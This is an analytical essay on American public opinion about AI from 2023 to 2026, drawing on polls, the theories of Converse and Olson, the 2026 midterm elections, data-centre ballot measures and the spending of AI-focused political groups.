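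Extinction would probably have ranked low in 2023 too, since far fewer people in YouGov's polls that year were very concerned about it than about jobs. Google search data are consistent with this. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when the CAIS statement came out in late May 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the chatbot suicides made news in August 2025.

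The 2026 dial tests suggest that campaigners in 2023 lacked an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Much of the CAIS statement's influence came from the executives and scientists who signed it, and that kind of appeal failed with conservatives in July 2026. It may have worked better in 2023, when agreement with the statement hardly differed by party.

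## Did they care enough to vote or organise?

Very few Americans in 2023 named AI when pollsters let them choose the subject. Gallup (2024) asked people by telephone to name the country's most important problem in their own words. It had no category for AI. Less than half a percent of people named the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", in September 2023. Nobody did in October or November, the months of President Biden's executive order on AI and the British safety summit. The category reached 1% in March 2024, about seven people out of 1,016.

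People sounded far more worried when a pollster raised the subject. In May 2023, 56% of voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very concerned about AI. Fox ranked that 11th of 15 concerns, level with climate change, while AI Impacts lists it as 13th of 16. AI came well behind crime (81%) and political divisions (79%), and eight points behind paying the bills. The pollsters also asked people for their main reaction to AI, without offering any answers. The most common replies, from 16%, were about fear or danger. Only 4% mentioned a threat to jobs, four months after 73% told Monmouth University that AI would hurt jobs and the economy.

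In April, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects AI could have on them or on society. 44% answered "only a little bit" and 27% "not at all", while 8% worried a lot or nearly all the time. When it repeated the question in early June, days after the CAIS statement was widely reported, the share who worried at least a fair amount had risen only from 29% to 32%. Daily worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with believing it would cause extinction.

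In the same month as the first of those polls, 46% told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities noted that people could have based their answers on how likely extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Rethink Priorities instead asked about a habit, which few people reported having.

Rethink Priorities said it had no figures for how much people worried about other things. Gallup's list of national problems offers a rough comparison. In March 2023, for each of its 14 problems, at most 39% of Americans worried "only a little" or "not at all", compared with about 72% for AI in April. The phrase "in your daily life" probably lowered reported worry about AI, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

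### Wide concern is normally shallow

Like AI, some other issues worried many more people than named them as the most important problem. In March 2024, Gallup asked people to name the most important problem and also asked how much they personally worried about particular problems.

| Problem | Worry "a great deal" when asked | Name it as the most important problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 55% | 11% |
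| Crime and violence | 53% | 3% |
| Illegal immigration | 48% | 28% |
| The environment | 37% | 2% |
| Unemployment | 33% | 2% |

The categories in the two columns don't match exactly, and people could name more than one problem. Even so, the gap is large for everything except immigration. A person can say they are very concerned about all 14 problems, but to name one they have to think of it ahead of everything else in the news.

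The environment row is the most useful comparison for AI. Only 2% of Americans named the environment in answer to Gallup's open question, yet it has had large organisations, lobbyists and marches for half a century. A low figure is therefore weak evidence that a movement is impossible. It is better evidence about elections, because candidates have little reason to campaign on a subject that only 1% of voters put first.

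### Converse: opinions that people don't really hold

The political scientist Philip Converse explained in 1964 how a poll can find a majority for a view that few people hold. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, he studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Only about 65% took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. On whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's 1956 answers matched their 1960 answers about as well as they matched their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers would have drifted further in four years than in two. Converse concluded that a small group had firm views on that question and that the rest answered more or less at random. Later critics, notably Christopher Achen in 1975, replied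 that vague questions had made real opinions look unstable.

The same thing could have happened with AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of the public firmly worried about both job losses and extinction, 10% firmly worried about neither, and the other 70% answered each question at random, with even odds of saying they were worried. A pollster would find 55% worried about jobs (20 + 35), 55% worried about extinction, and 37.5% worried about both (20 + 17.5), because a quarter of the random answerers would say "worried" twice. The correlation between the two answers (φ) would be 0.29, close to the 0.3 implied by the average link between AI concerns in the 2025 Clearer Thinking study.

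So a majority can report each worry, and the two can be moderately correlated, even if the committed group is only a fifth of respondents. In this example, nearly half of the people who report both worries do so by chance. If the pollster called back the people in that chance group, three-quarters of them would drop at least one worry.

Some 2023 results suggest that many people had no firm opinions about AI. In January, 9% of Americans told Monmouth University that AI would do more good than harm, while in April 48% told Rethink Priorities so. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities had offered a wider range of answers, but firm opinions would not have differed that much between the polls. Rethink Priorities warned that polls on such a new subject might be collecting "pseudo-opinions". Opinion in Britain was still unsettled in 2026, when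 between a quarter and a third of people in King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* neither agreed nor disagreed with general statements about AI.

But the extreme version of the argument, that everyone answered at random, can't be right. YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as the over-65s to worry about extinction, and random answers would not have produced that gap. Some people had settled views in 2023, but measuring how many would have meant asking the same people twice, and none of the 2023 polls described here published such a comparison.

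### Olson: why people with a shared interest stay at home

People can also hold a firm opinion and do nothing about it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a group wins a law that benefits all its members, those who did no work for it benefit as much as those who did, so each person does best by leaving the work to others.

Suppose a law on AI layoffs would be worth $1,000 to each of 50 million workers, or $50 billion in total. If one of them volunteers $100 worth of time and raises the law's chance of passing by one in ten million, the workers together gain $5,000 on average, fifty times the value of that time. The volunteer's own share is a hundredth of a cent, so a worker who considered only personal gain would not volunteer, however much they wanted the law.

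Olson called a large group in this position "latent". He argued that it would organise only if it could compel people to contribute, or offer contributors something that others didn't get. Small groups organise more easily because one member may gain enough to justify providing the shared benefit alone.

Olson's theory fits who organised over AI in 2023. The striking writers already had a union that collected dues, and any deal would directly affect their pay. Most office workers who worried about AI had no union. People who feared extinction had the hardest task, since preventing it would benefit everyone alive, including those who dismissed the risk. The AI companies were few and had a lot at stake, so the theory predicts that they would organise well.

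But the theory predicts less activism than actually occurs. The civil-rights and environmental movements both recruited many people who could have left the work to others. Anger, conscience and the company of friends bring people to meetings. A movement can begin with a small number of such people, and the national polls of 2023 were not designed to identify them.

On Converse's account, many worried people didn't act because they had no real opinion to act on, while on Olson's they had an opinion but no reason to spend time, money or effort on it. One test is to give people an easy way to act. If they share a concern and lack only organisation, many of them should take it.

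### How much weight AI carried from 2023 to 2026

The best repeated measures are the Fox News question about concern and Gallup's open question. The table also includes two questions about regulation, from Axios' *AI regulation is not a priority for Americans* (2023) and Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The March 2026 figure comes from Fox News (2026), and the latest Gallup figures come from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

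| Date | Pollster | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Fox News | Concern about AI | 56% extremely or very concerned |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | Gallup | Most important problem, in their own words | Under 0.5% named technology |
| November 2023 | Axios | Priority of regulating tech companies | 22% top priority |
| March 2024 | Gallup | Most important problem | 1% |
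| About 2025 | Fox News | Worry about AI | 63% extremely or very worried |
| March 2026 | Fox News | Concern about AI | 66% extremely or very concerned |
| May 2026 | Fox News | Urgency of federal action on AI regulation | 77% extremely or very urgent |
| April to September 2026 | Gallup | Most important problem | 1% or less |

The Axios headline overstated its evidence. The item that ranked 14th was about regulating technology companies in general, and another 35% called it important but a lower priority.

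Prompted concern about AI rose by ten points in three years, more than sampling error would explain. AI also moved up the list a little. In March 2026 it tied with the prospect of an Iranian nuclear bomb, above antisemitism (63%) but below inflation (86%), health care (81%) and unemployment (73%). Yet hardly more people named technology to Gallup in 2026 than in 2023. Some people who feared losing work to AI may have said "jobs" instead, but that answer had not grown either, at 2% or 3% in late 2023 and between 1% and 3% in 2026.

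### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Two polls of voters in the 2026 congressional elections seem to contradict each other. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Reason's headline, *It was a data center election after all* (2026), was based on a majority of voters telling exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue.

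Both results can be right, for the same reason that 56% were concerned about AI in 2023 while almost nobody named it. Someone who voted on the cost of living could still call data centres a major factor, especially if they blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how much either mattered alone. *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (PBS News, 2026) reported on election day that about four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues.

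*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) judged that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) added that AI probably affected issues that did decide them, such as the economy and anger about corruption. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* said Democrats won partly by using voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

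The clearest result came from local votes on data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI needs. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 ballot measures. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions. Members of Congress were more divided by party. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored them from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

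Newsweek also reported that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans were AI boosters. That is hard to interpret without knowing the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. The count was also early, and Democrats went on to flip more than 40 House seats.

#### Jobs on the campaign trail

Job losses were a theme of the campaign, though more as a source of unease than as a demand. In a Newsweek discussion reported by Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, described young union members in Michigan who feared spending years and taking on debt to learn a trade that AI would then eliminate. He said other voters felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

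When the moderator asked what politicians could offer these workers, Mamo replied that nobody yet had robust answers. Mamo mentioned training and rules on AI-related layoffs, but said the rules would be hard to enforce because it is difficult to prove that AI caused a layoff. Three years after the 2023 polls, candidates had no agreed remedy for a fear that many people shared.

#### How the pro-safety groups did

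Political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, by Gage's count. Of that, groups that wanted tighter control of AI spent $44.4 million and the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. Gage divides the groups that wanted tighter control into a safety camp, which fears catastrophe, and a populist camp, which objects mainly to who controls AI. The safety camp's main network, Public First, has the same name as the British polling firm.

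| Group | Main backers | Record in the races Gage names |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First network (safety) | Anthropic and some of its staff | All four Democrats won; one of five Republicans won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (populist) | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

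Gage lists the populists' record as 11 for 11, but both groups targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so they opposed ten different people. Nine of them were Republicans in a Democratic landslide, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the landslide.

The Public First network offers a slightly better test because it backed candidates of both parties. Gage's fuller list suggests that party mattered much more than safety groups' support, although Hashim wrote the morning after the election that the groups had "won big". If voters had been rewarding caution on AI, more than one of the five Republicans the network backed might have won. A proper test would compare those five with similar Republicans it didn't back.

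The network's funding is also weak evidence of mass support. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm. This is an example of Olson's small group, because one company can fund a goal it shares with millions of people whether or not they are organised.

### Who worked together, and who didn't

The clearest early alliance came in 2024, when safety campaigners and the actors' union both backed California's SB 1047, probably for different reasons.

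Opposition to a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress considered in 2025, also brought together people with different complaints. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes the newsletter's editor lamenting that safety advocates kept losing every major policy fight. Less than 24 hours later, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz and the moratorium was dead. Safety advocates had wanted it defeated, but Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee has a large music industry, had spoken of protecting children and creators from technology companies.

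By 2026, unions and AI workers were funding campaigns together. The Guardrails Alliance drew money from employees of AI companies and from two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. This comes closest to the joint movement imagined in 2023, because it united workers who feared for their professions with people who built the technology. However, Gage puts the alliance in the populist camp, whose members think the problem is who controls AI. Its stated goal was to make AI money "politically toxic", which a person could support without fearing extinction.

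The safety and populist groups mostly worked separately. The populists had no target in any of the races where Gage says the Public First network backed a candidate. Their strategies also differed, since the safety network wanted both parties to take up the issue, while Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance wanted Democrats to be the party that stood up to the industry.

Some critics of the industry kept their distance from safety advocates altogether. AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that studies the industry's power, asked whose interests the "disproportionate focus on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) served. It wanted AI campaigners to join movements against economic inequality and the power of rich technologists, and to choose issues rooted in people's lives. This agenda suits workers but offers little to people whose main fear is extinction. Gage notes that the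 AI ethics camp, which has long been concerned with bias and discrimination, had influence in 2026 but spent nothing on elections.

The widest alliances were also the loosest. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, described a backlash that was creating "strange bedfellows", such as the left-wing senator and Donald Trump's former strategist. A joint movement would have needed to agree both on what to oppose and on a law, and agreeing on a law is much harder.

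### Was the constituency there in 2023, or did later events create it?

One argument that people were already willing to act in 2023 is that opinion changed little afterwards. Concern in the Fox News polls rose by only ten points between 2023 and 2026, and answers to Gallup's open question barely changed. The number of people asking for votes and money grew much more. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Once local ballots gave voters an easy way to act, they took it almost everywhere. On this view, the public of 2023 was what Olson called a latent group, and organisers only reached it three years later.

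In 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, even though no more than 1% of people had named AI as the country's top problem in the preceding months. That share was also tiny in 2023, and sceptics often cite it as evidence against a movement that year, but it could not have shown that people would refuse to act.

The argument that events created the constituency starts with the winning cause in 2026, which was opposition to data centres. None of the 2023 polls described here asked about them. Mills reports objections to electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. These problems affect a particular town, and a town facing one large project is much closer to Olson's small group than a nation worried about unemployment is. The success of that opposition is therefore poor evidence that people who feared deepfakes or extinction would have organised.

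The people who worried had also changed. Young adults went from among the least pessimistic about the national job market in 2023 to the most pessimistic in 2026, while concern about extinction fell. Persily thought AI executives' warnings about job losses had added to people's anxieties, and some of the best-known warnings came after 2023. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. By April 2026, 56% of the British public agreed, according to King's College London.

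There is some evidence that opposition to data centres reflected wider fears. People in Cygnal's focus groups called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI and an older distrust of social-media companies shaped how people saw the buildings. If so, part of the feeling behind the 2026 votes existed in 2023, when most Americans already expected AI to lead to job losses and distrusted the companies developing it. But people could have directed those feelings at many causes, and the local costs that turned them against data centres came later.

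It is hard to separate the two accounts with polls of different people in different years. Comparing places won't work either, because even YouGov's sample of 20,810 in April 2023 contained only about seven people per county, too few to tell whether the towns that later voted against data centres had been more worried about AI. Pew Research Center has a better chance, because some of the people it polled in August 2023 may still be on its panel. If the constituency already existed, the people who have since campaigned or donated over AI should mostly be those who told Pew in 2023 that they were more concerned than excited. If later events created it, many of these campaigners and donors should have been untroubled in 2023.
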